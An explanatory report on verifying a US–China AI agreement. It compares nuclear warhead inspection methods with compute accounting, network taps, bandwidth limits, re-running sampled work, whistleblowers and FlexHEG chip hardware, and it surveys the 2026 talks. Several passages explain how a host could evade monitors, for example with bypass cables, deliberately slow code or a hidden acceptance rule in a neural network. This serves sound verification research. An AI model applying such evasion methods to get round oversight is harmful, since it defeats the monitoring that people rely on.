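4. A neutron source shines through each object, and the detectors add the new counts to their preloads.
5. If the object matches the reference, every detector shows N_max, apart from random variation.

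For example, if N_max is 1,200 and a genuine warhead lets 500 neutrons reach a detector, the host preloads 700. A genuine warhead brings the total to about 1,200, with a typical random error of 35. A fake that lets 600 neutrons through brings it to about 1,300, which is suspicious. Every genuine warhead produces the same flat result whatever its design, so the inspector learns only that the object matches.

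A dishonest host could preload one set of detectors to match a fake warhead. But the inspector chooses which set to use on which warhead, so with one fake and one reference warhead, there is an even chance that the sets will be swapped. If the test always detects a swap, the host has a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3 percent, of going undetected for five rounds. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50 percent after one round and 95 percent after five.

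Larger batches improve the inspector's odds of catching a cheating host in a single round. If nine of ten objects are fakes and the host prepares nine matching sets, the one honest set has a 1 in 10 chance of going to the genuine warhead. If the test also misses 10 percent of wrong pairings, the host's chance of escaping detection is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19 percent. Further rounds would reduce that chance.

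### What the experiments and critics found

Philippe and colleagues used two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel, hidden under an aluminium cover, in place of a warhead. Their seven detectors had no electronics and recorded neutrons as visible bubbles. They tested each arrangement ten times and added up the counts.

When the hidden cubes matched the reference, the result was flat, as the theory predicted. The test clearly detected when the pattern was reversed left to right, when a steel cube was added and when one was removed. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium gave a weaker signal, which chance alone would produce about 1.3 percent of the time. Negotiators would have to decide whether that counted as a failure. The experiment shows the basic method works, but it used no nuclear material and tested the objects from only one angle.

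A panel of specialists, mostly from Sandia, examined the proposal in 2014. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, reports that the method shows only that objects are alike. Without a trusted warhead for comparison, the inspector could be checking identical empty containers. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* suggests obtaining this reference warhead by choosing a weapon at random during an unannounced visit to a missile base, then moving it under joint guard. A state is unlikely to keep fakes on the missiles it relies on, but both sides would have to watch the reference warhead continuously.

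The panel also found that a failed test could reveal secrets. If the object is slightly out of position, the outlines of its parts appear in the counts. If the neutron source never switches on, the detectors show the whole preload, from which the inspector could work out how many neutrons pass through each part of the warhead. Glaser tells Davinroy in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* that a host who cheats is likely to expose the secret. He treats this risk as a deterrent, but an honest host with faulty equipment faces it too.

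Marleau and colleagues considered the inspector's last-minute choice one of the more important parts of the proposal. The choice makes cheating risky even when the host owns the equipment, and it would work with other kinds of measurement.

Sandia later developed CONFIDANTE, a system that avoids preloading the detector with secret information, according to R&D World. In *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (2025), Lyu, Lyu and colleagues at the China Institute of Atomic Energy propose replacing the template with a neural network trained on simulated measurements. They argue that templates can leak secrets and can check only warheads of the same design. The team had completed only the first step by May 2025, according to The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025).

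Chinese interest in zero-knowledge inspection is encouraging for any future agreement, since both countries now have specialists who know the method. But the neural network could contain a hidden rule for accepting a particular fake, and it is hard to show that a large network has no such rule. The bubble detectors avoided this problem because an inspector can count bubbles by eye.

### Processors from the 1970s

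Kütt and Glaser built an information barrier from an Apple IIe home computer. Its 6502 processor, designed in the 1970s, has only 4,237 transistors and is so slow that it has little spare capacity for hidden functions. It is also implausible that its makers planted a flaw forty years ago to defeat an inspection device that nobody had yet designed. Enthusiasts have since photographed the chip and worked out its complete circuit, so both sides could compare a sample with a public plan.

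The device measures gamma rays from an object and sorts them into 12 energy ranges. It then compares the counts with a template:

χ² = sum over the 12 ranges of (M − T)² ÷ T

M is the object's count in a range and T is the template's count. The object matches the template if the total is below a limit, which the two sides would negotiate. In tests, a cobalt-60 source stood in for a genuine warhead, and the same source with a little caesium-137 added stood in for a fake. The device clearly separated 150 measurements of the "genuine" source from 150 of the "fake", and each measurement took two or three minutes. The program is about 4,000 bytes long, short enough for both sides to check every instruction.

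The prototype still needed newer parts that inspectors would have to check, including a ready-made power module and a chip to convert the detector's signals into numbers. A host might also put a modern circuit inside an old-looking package. Kütt and Glaser suggest examining the processors with X-ray microscopes or finding a way to confirm their age.

### Joint design and dismantling a sample

MacArthur and colleagues describe a procedure that lets each side check the equipment but gives neither the last chance to examine the inspection device alone. The two sides design the device together, and neither may include a part the other does not understand. The host checks several finished copies for leaks. The inspector then picks one at random for the inspection and takes at least one other home to examine. The remaining copies go into storage under both sides' seals. The two sides test the chosen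 device together before using it.

Tolk adds that the laboratory often destroys the samples it examines and never returns them for use. The inspector has to take the samples before they are used to measure anything sensitive, because afterwards they may contain secrets. Tolk also recommends buying parts anonymously where possible, so that the seller cannot prepare a special version for the inspection.

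For strong protection, the inspector must choose from a large batch and dismantle a good share of it. If the host makes ten devices and the inspector uses one and dismantles three, the host's best strategy is to alter two, which gives about a 13 percent chance that the inspector uses an altered device and dismantles only unaltered ones. Dismantling all nine of the others would still leave the host a 10 percent chance, because the host could alter a single device and hope the inspector chose it. With 100 devices, the host's best chance would be about 11 percent if the inspector dismantled three, but only about 1.5 percent if the inspector dismantled 30. These figures assume that the laboratory recognises any alteration it sees.

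Random selection requires each side to guard the devices on the host's territory between selection and inspection. MacArthur and colleagues acknowledge that how to carry out random selection in practice is poorly understood, and that it can become expensive. They also assume that both governments want the agreement to succeed, which might not hold for rivals.

Engineers used similar ideas in seismic sensors for monitoring a ban on nuclear tests. Anderson's chapter explains that a country could disown a signed reading by claiming an official had defected with the key. The designers therefore had the sensor create its own key after both sides had sealed it, so that no official would have a copy. A foreign inspector has no such assurance about a chip whose manufacturer installs the key at the factory, as Nvidia does.

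### What treaties used

Past arms treaties mostly avoided the need to look inside warheads. Princeton University explains that inspectors counted delivery systems, such as submarines and missile silos, without requiring anyone to dismantle warheads. Under START, the United States cut the wings off B-52 bombers and left them in the Arizona desert for Russia to see, according to Mobility Engineering's *How to Dismantle a Nuclear Bomb*.

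| Method | How far it has got |
|---|---|
| Counting or visibly destroying delivery systems | Used in US–Russian treaties |
| Instruments supplied by the inspector | Used in most IAEA inspections |
| Signed reports from sensors in missile silos | Planned in the 1970s, never used |
| Information barriers for warheads | Several prototypes, none acceptable to both sides |
| Zero-knowledge comparison | Laboratory tests on substitute objects |
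| 1970s processors | A working prototype, tested on weak radioactive sources |
| Joint design of a device | Partly demonstrated |
| Random selection with dismantling | Recommended, but little studied in practice |

The methods used in treaties did not require the host to expose a warhead to equipment it distrusted. The more ambitious methods still face technical problems, and no treaty has needed them. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* notes that researchers have not settled on a best method after decades of work.

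### Where AI chips differ

Plutonium emits radiation that reveals its type and amount, but a chip emits no comparable signal that identifies the model it is training. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), which is mainly about military machines such as drones, notes that AI software runs without obvious outward signs. Electronics give off faint electromagnetic signals, and the paper suggests recording them to detect when a system starts running different code. The recordings could show an inspector that the program had changed, but not whether the new one broke an agreement.

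Zero-knowledge warhead checks also require a genuine object for comparison. An inspector could obtain a genuine H100, but permitted training runs have no single reference because developers constantly change their models and data.

Kütt and Glaser's approach might work for a simple device that monitors a data centre, but not for the AI chips inside it. An H100 has about 19 million times as many transistors as the 6502, so examining them all would be a huge task, and the inspector would still have to understand the software.

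Chips are better suited than warheads to random selection. Manufacturers produce them in large numbers, so an inspector could take dozens apart without noticeably reducing the host's computing capacity. The manufacturer might object to exposing its commercial secrets, but the inspection would not reveal nuclear weapon designs.

Software is the hardest difference to overcome. Once inspectors have confirmed a warhead, they can seal its container and check the seal later, but a data centre's operator can load a new program minutes after inspectors leave, without touching the hardware. Mittelsteadt suggests recording a hash of the approved software and comparing it with later versions, much as attestation does. This check has to continue for as long as the agreement lasts, however, and a device that signs a report every hour produces 8,760 signatures a year, any of which could contain hidden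 information.

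## Verification that the United States and China could both use

An AI agreement would need checks on what data centres compute as well as on their equipment, because a data centre can start a new program at any time. Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a single model. The EU's AI Act already uses this threshold. As Ansari explains, developers of general-purpose models above it take on extra duties, such as reporting serious incidents. Each government would want evidence that the other was staying below the limit, but neither would hand over its models or reveal what its armed forces were computing.

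Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a more ambitious version of such a deal, in which a coalition led by the two countries would restrict both the scale of training and dangerous research. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI. Verification is a key part of their proposal because the parties do not trust each other. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks that a pact could work without trust, but that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

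### Four things to check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divide the task into four checks:

1. The host's declared jobs really produced the models and outputs it says they did.
2. Those models, data and code have the properties the agreement requires, such as a training run below the limit.
3. The host has accounted for all the work in its known data centres.
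4. The host has no hidden data centres, or scattered collections of chips, large enough to break the rule.

Baker and colleagues consider only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, so universities and small companies could be exempt from inspection. They also warn that verifying that a run stayed below a compute limit does not show that the limit makes anyone safer. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute, so a limit that is safe today might be too high in three years.

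### Counting chips and chip-hours

An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The forbidden run would therefore take:

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 6.9 million chip-hours

One forbidden run would occupy 10,000 chips for 29 days, or about 7 million chip-hours. If a country declared a million such chips, they would provide 720 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the run would need slightly less than 1 percent of them.

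Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe compute accounting, in which each data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and inspectors check it. The host then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. These hours have to be added up across sites and months, because a host that left 0.1 percent unexplained every month would have enough for a forbidden run after ten months.

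Inspectors could start simply, by visiting each declared site, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none left. Scher and Thiergart say governments could do this immediately, whereas secure location checks for the same purpose would probably need better protection for the chips' keys. The host has the best opportunity to cheat because it writes the register and controls the building. The count would also reveal the host's total compute to the other side.

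China would have particular trouble with the opening count. Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into the country vary widely, and Beijing may not know the true number. Owners would have little reason to declare smuggled chips unless Washington promised not to punish them or their suppliers. With 10,000 undeclared chips, about 2 percent of Epoch AI's central estimate, a developer could complete the forbidden run in a month.

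### Looking for undeclared data centres

Satellites can photograph construction, cooling equipment and power lines without the host's permission. Ansari adds that infrared imaging can detect heat from an undeclared site. Ten thousand H100s with their servers and cooling would draw about 14 megawatts (MW), which is hard to hide in an empty field but much easier to hide beside a steelworks.

But power use does not show what a building is used for. Ansari notes that climate simulations and financial modelling can look like AI training, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms. Small training runs are even harder to detect. Training BLOOM, an earlier language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of only 0.15 MW.

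A cheat could also divide the 10,000 chips among twenty sites that each drew 0.7 MW and connect them over the internet. Scher and Thiergart therefore think tracking chips is more reliable than searching for buildings. A few factories make almost all advanced chips, so inspectors could count the chips at the start and then follow them to declared sites. The monitoring would have to cover Chinese factories as well as TSMC's, and it could not recover chips that went missing before it began. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

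### Recording the traffic between chips

A large training run divides its work among thousands of chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results, including gradients (the corrections that training makes to a model). Devices called network taps can record this traffic on the cables, and Baker and colleagues propose using taps that both sides have vetted.

Handing over the recordings would be dangerous, because someone with all of them might be able to reconstruct the model. The recorder could instead encrypt the traffic, leave the recording on the host's premises and give the inspector only a hash, which would reveal any later change to the recording. Computers that both sides trusted could then analyse the original recording and report whether it matched the declared job.

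Nobody yet knows how to reliably show, from a record of everything the chips sent each other, that the cluster ran the declared job and nothing else. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem. The host might also lay an extra cable that bypassed the recorder, so inspectors would need to examine the wiring. The host would worry that the recorder contained a hidden transmitter, or that its signatures carried secret messages like those Simmons discovered. The two sides would therefore have to design the recorder together and take apart a sample, as weapons laboratories have proposed for warhead detectors. Some versions could fit existing AI chips, but the strongest would need new hardware around the chips.

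Another option is to limit the traffic instead of recording it. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry the text that a chatbot receives and produces, but not the gradients of a training run spread over many such groups.

Suppose the link carries one megabyte a second. At four bytes each, it could send about 250,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) every second. Training a model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) produces about 200 gigabytes of gradients at each step, if each gradient takes two bytes. Sending them over the link would take more than two days, and a training run may need tens of thousands of steps. A group of 128 chips working alone would need about six years to reach 10²⁵ operations.

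The limit might not stay effective. If engineers learned to train the same model while exchanging a thousandth as much data, each exchange would take 200 seconds and 10,000 steps would take 23 days. Inspectors would then have to slow the link further. O'Gara and colleagues describe a related method that uses encrypted connections to confirm which chips belong to a cluster. The method could also cap the number of chips in the cluster.

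A speed limit has a great advantage for military sites because inspectors need to see the cables and monitor the equipment but, according to Scher and Thiergart, do not need to see any code. An army could run secret models on such a cluster without explaining what they were for. It could not use the cluster for large training runs, so this method would not help with a military site that was allowed to do them.

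### What power meters add

Baker and colleagues also propose sensors that measure physical signals such as power use, which would show whether the declared jobs explained all the work a cluster had done. Engineers could add such meters to existing hardware, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, but the meters could not confirm anything about the computation inside a chip.

Software can already identify many training jobs from measurements of this kind. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power, network traffic and memory use. The operators in those tests were not trying to deceive anyone, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on training disguised as other work. Scher and Thiergart expect classification from power readings alone to be difficult against a state. They see more promise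 in giving inspectors temporary access to the code, so that the inspectors can learn what each job's readings normally look like.

### Re-running samples of declared work

Inspectors can test the register by repeating some of the work in it. A check might proceed like this:

1. The host divides its work into segments. For each one, it stores the code, the data, the state of the model at the start and the result.
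2. It gives the inspector a hash of each record, so that it cannot rewrite the record later.
3. The inspector chooses segments at random.
4. The host takes those records to a facility that both sides guard, where computers repeat the work.
5. The computers report only whether the results match and whether the job obeyed the rules.

The inspector doesn't need to repeat much. If 1 percent of declared segments are false, each random choice has a 99 percent chance of missing them. The chance that 300 choices find at least one is:

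1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95, or 95 percent

The number of segments an inspector must check depends on the share that are false, and hardly at all on the total. In a country with a million declared chips, a forbidden run hidden in one month's register would make up about 1 percent of the register, so 300 checks that month would have about a 95 percent chance of exposing it. Spreading the run over a year would reduce the false share to about 0.08 percent, but at 300 checks a month the inspector would make 3,600 checks that year and have about the same chance of finding a false segment. With ten million declared chips, the same run would be a tenth of the share, so the inspector would need ten times as many checks.

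These odds apply only to work in the register. If the host trains the model on hidden chips, every declared segment may be true, and the inspector would then find nothing wrong no matter how many it re-runs. The effectiveness of re-running therefore depends on the chip count and the search for undeclared sites.

The calculation also assumes that repeating a segment always reveals a lie. If it does so only half the time, 300 checks have a 78 percent chance of catching the host, and the inspector needs about 600 to get back to 95 percent. Honest work can also fail the check, because AI chips do not always produce the same numbers twice. If that caused 1 percent of honest segments to fail, the inspector would see about three false alarms in 300 checks. Baker and colleagues examine ways to control this variation.

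A host could cheat without reporting any false results. It could write deliberately slow code, declare that a job took ten hours, and use the chips' spare capacity for a forbidden run. An inspector who repeated the declared job would get the same result in the same time. To catch the cheating, the inspector would need to estimate how fast the job could have run, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. They also want tests for code and data designed to fool a partial re-run.

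The facility may be the hardest part. Its size is manageable, since repeating 300 segments that each used 1,000 chips for an hour would keep a 1,000-chip cluster busy for twelve and a half days. But both sides have to trust that it won't leak the code, data and model states that pass through it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Neither side would trust the other's chips to re-run the segments. Using both American and Chinese chips might expose a false answer, but it would also give each side's chips access to the other's secrets.

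Some agreements might require a safety test as well as a limit on size. Confidential computing, the chip feature that protects data during processing, could let one side supply a model and the other supply the test. Both would approve the code in advance, and each would learn only the score. The Advisory Board warns that this protection probably wouldn't hold against every state. The test may also be poor, since researchers still cannot reliably measure many important properties of AI models.

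### Whistleblowers and interviews

A secret training run needs people to build the site, maintain the chips and write the software. An agreement could let inspectors interview these workers, and could protect and reward those who report a violation. Both methods have precedents and need no new hardware.

Suppose 200 people know about a secret run and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is 87 percent. If the government instead picks 50 loyal people who each have a 0.1 percent chance of reporting, the chance falls to 5 percent. The result depends almost entirely on numbers that an inspector cannot measure. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. Baker and colleagues' view seems the safer assumption for a state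 that can watch its employees and punish their families. A report would also become less likely if AI systems did more of the work, because fewer people would need to know about the run.

The host could coach its staff, and a hostile government could send a false whistleblower to trigger an inspection of a site it wanted to spy on. An honest witness might also reveal unrelated military secrets. Baker and colleagues therefore favour private channels with a narrow scope. They say better lie detection might help interviewers but warn that governments could abuse it.

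### The six layers

Baker and colleagues group the main verification methods into six layers. Each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself if fully built, and the others would catch what it missed.

| Layer | Who would build or run it | How someone could rig it | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chip designers | The designer hides a backdoor, or the owner attacks the hardware | Detailed records of the chip's work |
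| Network taps | Both sides, from a shared design | The host bypasses them, or either side alters them | Models and data |
| Power meters and other sensors | Both sides, from a shared design | The host disguises jobs or alters readings | The timing and scale of work |
| Whistleblower programmes | A body both sides accept | The host intimidates staff, or a rival sends a false witness | Secrets unrelated to the agreement |
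| Interviews | Inspectors | The host coaches or replaces staff | Secrets in the answers |
| National intelligence | Each government alone | The target stages a deception, or the accuser invents evidence | Spies and methods, if the accuser shows its proof |

Features inside the chips could give the most complete picture of what the chips did, but they require the most trust in the manufacturer, and owners might have to replace insecure chips. Taps and sensors require less of that trust because engineers can design them separately and attach them to chips already in use.

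Some of the layers share weaknesses, so they are not fully independent. Network taps and power sensors would probably both rely on a trusted cluster to analyse the evidence, so a corrupted cluster could defeat both. Whistleblowing and interviews both fail if everyone involved is loyal or afraid. Intelligence agencies have other sources, but a government can reject their accusation by saying they made it up.

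Baker and colleagues drew on published research and 18 expert interviews, and outlined a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified. This is some reason for optimism, but it is much weaker evidence than a device that has survived an attack. They expect that states could circumvent the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, and they recommend pilot projects and attempts to break the designs.

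### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would put an inspector inside the machine. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe it as a substitute for a trusted third party, which rival governments would struggle to find. The design has four main parts:

- The *guarantee processor* is a separate, general-purpose processor between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read everything that enters or leaves the chip and some of what happens inside.
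- The *sealed enclosure* contains the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. If someone tries to open it, a separate circuit erases the secret keys. It could also disable the AI chip permanently.
- The *rules* are programs that the guarantee processor runs. They might only report what the chip did, or they might stop a job that broke an agreement.
- The *update authority* decides who can change the rules. It could be the chip's owner, or a set number of governments acting together.

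To check the 10²⁵ limit, the guarantee processor on each chip would count the operations that the chip contributed to a training run. The processors would exchange their counts over encrypted links, add them up, and sign one statement that the total was below the limit, without disclosing the total or anything about the model. The inspector would learn much less than from a power log or a copy of the traffic.

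But the guarantee processor would see all the secrets, so both countries would have to trust its design. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source and the supply chain to be monitored to every party's satisfaction. A Chinese engineer who had read the published plans would still need to know that the factory had followed them. One way to check would be to compare a scan of the finished chip with its design, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. This should be easier for a small guarantee processor than for the GPU beside it.

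The authority to update firmware carries the same dangers as a kill switch. Petrie and colleagues suggest that devices might have to install new firmware at regular intervals, such as every three months, or stop working. These updates would fix security flaws and introduce new rules. But if each update needed both governments' signatures, as with shared permits, either government could stop every FlexHEG chip in both countries within three months by refusing to sign.

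Petrie and colleagues propose some protection against shutdown. The circuit that destroys keys would be isolated from the guarantee processor, so nobody could trigger it remotely. They also discuss "irrevocably allowed workloads", jobs that later rules could never forbid. Hospitals and power companies might insist on such a guarantee, but it would protect them in a dispute only if it survived a missed update. A simpler FlexHEG that only reported activity and never blocked it would avoid the shutdown risk. It would be enough for an agreement that left governments to decide how to respond to cheating.

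### How soon the tools could work

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rated each on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The mechanisms that treaties need most were the least mature. They include meters inside the chips, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and enforcement built into hardware. Cloud companies' billing records are available now, but they suit domestic regulation better because the regulator can compel the company to cooperate.

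The H100 already has on-chip meters that track operations and memory use, but its engineers intended them for finding faults, and people can access them through the firmware. Ansari considers on-chip meters the weakest option against a determined cheat. A FlexHEG enclosure would be easier to protect but would create a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread widely enough. If work began in April 2026, when the study appeared, the chips would be widespread enough between late 2031 and 2034.

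By then the chip industry may have changed. Hardware rules are practical partly because so few companies make advanced chips, and Ansari argues that this opportunity is shrinking. If China built a large chip industry, an agreement would need Chinese manufacturers to adopt the same mechanisms. The ratings come from a review of published work, and Ansari used the more cautious source where sources disagreed. Secret or recent prototypes could therefore be further along than the ratings indicate.

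Scher and Thiergart similarly concluded in 2024 that most of the methods they studied needed years of research, but they were more hopeful about some. Bandwidth limits would probably require only minor changes to existing technology. Engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years, then add it to existing chips, though that estimate excludes manufacturing and installing it everywhere. Experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagreed even more widely about hardware that could satisfy rival states. Optimists expected it to take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while pessimists thought it was impossible.

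Scher and Thiergart point out that access to sites can often replace technology. Two governments that wanted a deal next year could count chips, install cameras, slow the links between clusters and interview staff. The gap Ansari identifies is therefore most serious for governments that will not admit inspectors. Those governments also have the most to gain from a device that reveals almost nothing, so Beijing or Washington may reasonably wait for better hardware, even if that delays an agreement for years.

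### Chinese proposals and objections

Scholars from both countries have begun to work on verification together. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), who include the Chinese scholars Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong, published the joint paper *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* on 24 November. They propose turning broad goals into specific claims that someone can check, and discuss three approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They also want research on verification that both countries can trust. They don't present any of this as official policy, and they say workable arrangements would need more testing and discussions with public authorities and industry.

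Chinese leaders have spoken more generally. At a 2026 AI forum, Xi Jinping called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI wants an international agreement and collected statements that make one seem possible, so its selection is not neutral. Xi's phrase could equally describe monitoring by China's own regulators or inspections by foreigners. Before the two presidents met in May, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, urged both countries to "check brakes before setting off", a phrase that also doesn't specify who would do the checking.

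China's clearest objection came in the H20 dispute, when its internet regulator complained about remote tracking and shutdown. A FlexHEG with compulsory updates could do both, so Beijing would presumably reject one controlled by an American company. The complaint applies much less to a power meter that Chinese engineers helped design, and hardly at all to a whistleblower programme, although such a programme would raise questions about state secrets.

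China may also object to an agreement's terms rather than the equipment. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that Beijing won't accept a deal to slow AI development that leaves China permanently in second place, and that Washington should threaten to restrict trade to encourage a mutual agreement. The claim about Beijing is an American reading of Chinese interests, but China's effort to end its dependence on American chips supports it. Chinese negotiators could ask for looser export controls in return for accepting inspections. Baker and colleagues, like the supporters of permits, think reliable checks could replace some sales bans.

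### The talks of 2026

The two governments had held only one round of AI talks before, in Geneva in 2024. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* calls that round a failure and notes that Foreign Ministry officials, not technical experts, led the Chinese delegation. It adds that verification problems would complicate any agreement.

In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to restart talks on AI. China announced the new dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington initially issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former US officials argued the talks would serve American security by giving Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. That argument could give Chinese security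 officials a reason to say as little as possible.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for reporting AI incidents when he met Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Chinese news agency Xinhua called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive" (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Later that month, the two presidents agreed at the White House to set up the reporting channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

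On 10 November, Bessent said the two countries also expected to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules for AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

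None of these reported commitments requires either country to let the other check anything. An alert channel depends on a government choosing to report its own accident. The military promise would be even harder to verify than a training limit, because an inspector would have to know who made a decision inside a command centre. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the promise will work.

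The exchange on testing comes closest to verification. If American and Chinese engineers agreed on how to test a model for dangerous abilities, a later agreement could use the same test in a jointly guarded facility. The missing technology has some support from industry. On 28 July, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*.

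## Safeguards compared: what each prevents and what it costs

Monitoring hardware that both Washington and Beijing would trust may be years away, or may never arrive. Designers can still choose how much a monitoring system collects, what it can do to a chip, who keeps the records and who holds the keys. These choices can reduce the risk that someone reads the data, falsifies it or takes over the system, but each has drawbacks, and some safeguards work against others.

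### Reporting only a country or region

Someone who steals a location log learns less if the chips never reported a precise location. An export regulator mostly needs to know that a chip has not gone to China, and rarely needs to know which Malaysian city it is in.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could blur its position by waiting before it replies. A chip 50 km from a landmark server in Singapore might answer in 1 millisecond (ms), which would place it within 100 km of the server at fibre speed. Any reply within about 13 ms shows that the chip is outside China, so the chip could wait until 12 ms and reveal only that it was within 1,200 km. The check would then be less reliable for the owner, because a little congestion could delay the reply past the limit and make a chip outside China fail.

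The chip could also do the timing itself. It would send an anonymous signal to the landmark, measure how long the reply took, and report to the regulator only that it was in a permitted area. The landmark would then have no record of where any particular chip was. But the result would depend on the chip's own clock, so an owner who managed to slow it could make a forbidden location look permitted. The ordinary check avoids this risk because the landmark does the timing.

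*Private Proofs of When and Where* (Girish, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) describes how a device can prove that it is inside a region without revealing anything else about its position. One use it mentions is proving that a GPU is in a US data centre. Landmarks send timed challenges that cover every permitted point. The device answers the challenges for its true position, sends dummy answers for the other points, and encrypts all the answers with a key it has fixed in advance. It then proves, without disclosing the key, that one of the encrypted answers was correct. It could also keep the answers encrypted and reveal one only if an investigator asked where it had been on a particular day.

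This is a mathematical result, not a tested product, and it assumes that the landmarks follow the procedure. Accomplices near the landmarks can also answer for a device that is somewhere else, which defeats any location proof that relies only on ordinary signals. Preventing this requires quantum signals or a strong assumption, such as that a key never leaves the chip, which the simple timing check already assumes.

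If chips report only their region, anyone who reads the reports learns less, but the keys are as exposed as before. The benefit disappears if the same software collects other revealing data. Nvidia's location software indicates the country where a chip is running, according to Wccftech, but the power readings that Fleet Intelligence collects could reveal more about a developer's plans than a street address would.

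### Leaving out any disabling function

If a location system cannot disable chips, someone who steals its keys cannot use it to shut down a data centre. An intruder could still try to disable chips through Nvidia's firmware updates, but would have to write the code and get it signed.

The tradeoff is weaker enforcement. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* notes that if Nvidia discovered smuggled GPUs in China, it could not switch them off, though the data might show how they got there. Investigators could then pursue the seller and try to stop the next shipment, but the chips already in China would keep working.

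In an agreement between rivals, chips that only report compliance may even make cheating less attractive than chips that block forbidden work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which develops the FlexHEG proposal, compares the two designs. With reporting alone, a government that catches the other side cheating can drop its own limits at once. With enforcement, the cheat may have spent years developing a way around the rules while the honest side's chips are still locked, and could then refuse to sign any change to the rules.

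The paper supports this with a simple model in which each side decides whether to break the deal first. It suggests that both would keep the deal if they saw at least a 10 percent chance that an unrestrained race would end in catastrophe, valued winning at about 1.5 times the present balance of power, and had at most a 75 percent chance of winning by cheating. At those values, if defeat and catastrophe both count as zero, cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01 times the present balance, roughly the same as keeping the deal. The deal is therefore much safer between governments that fear catastrophe more than defeat. The argument for reporting alone also fails if a breach lasting a few hours could be decisive, which the paper considered implausible in 2025.

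### Keeping records outside government

Supporters of the Chip Security Act argue in *Separating Fact From Fiction* that the Act would protect privacy because companies would receive the location data and would notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That would limit what US officials routinely saw, although the Act's June 2026 text also lets the Commerce Department build a central database.

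Company custody is weaker protection against a foreign intelligence service. The hackers behind Salt Typhoon got American surveillance data by breaking into telephone companies. If a central database had a 5 percent chance of a serious breach in a year, ten separate company databases with the same chance each would have about a 40 percent chance of at least one breach, though a thief would be very unlikely to get all ten. Dividing the records therefore makes small losses more common but a complete loss less likely, which helps a government worried about a rival getting a full map of its chips, but not a company whose own site is the target.

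Companies also have a commercial reason to overlook diversion. Independent auditors could check them, but Avellar and Grunewald note that no system yet exists to accredit these auditors. BIS would also have to assign the auditor, to prevent companies from using a "friendly" one like the one alleged in the Super Micro case.

A neutral international body would suit an agreement better because neither government would control the records, but finding one that both would trust is difficult. The FlexHEG proposal aims to use hardware in place of such a body, but it would still need one to keep a register of powerful AI chips. With the hardware, that body would need to know less.

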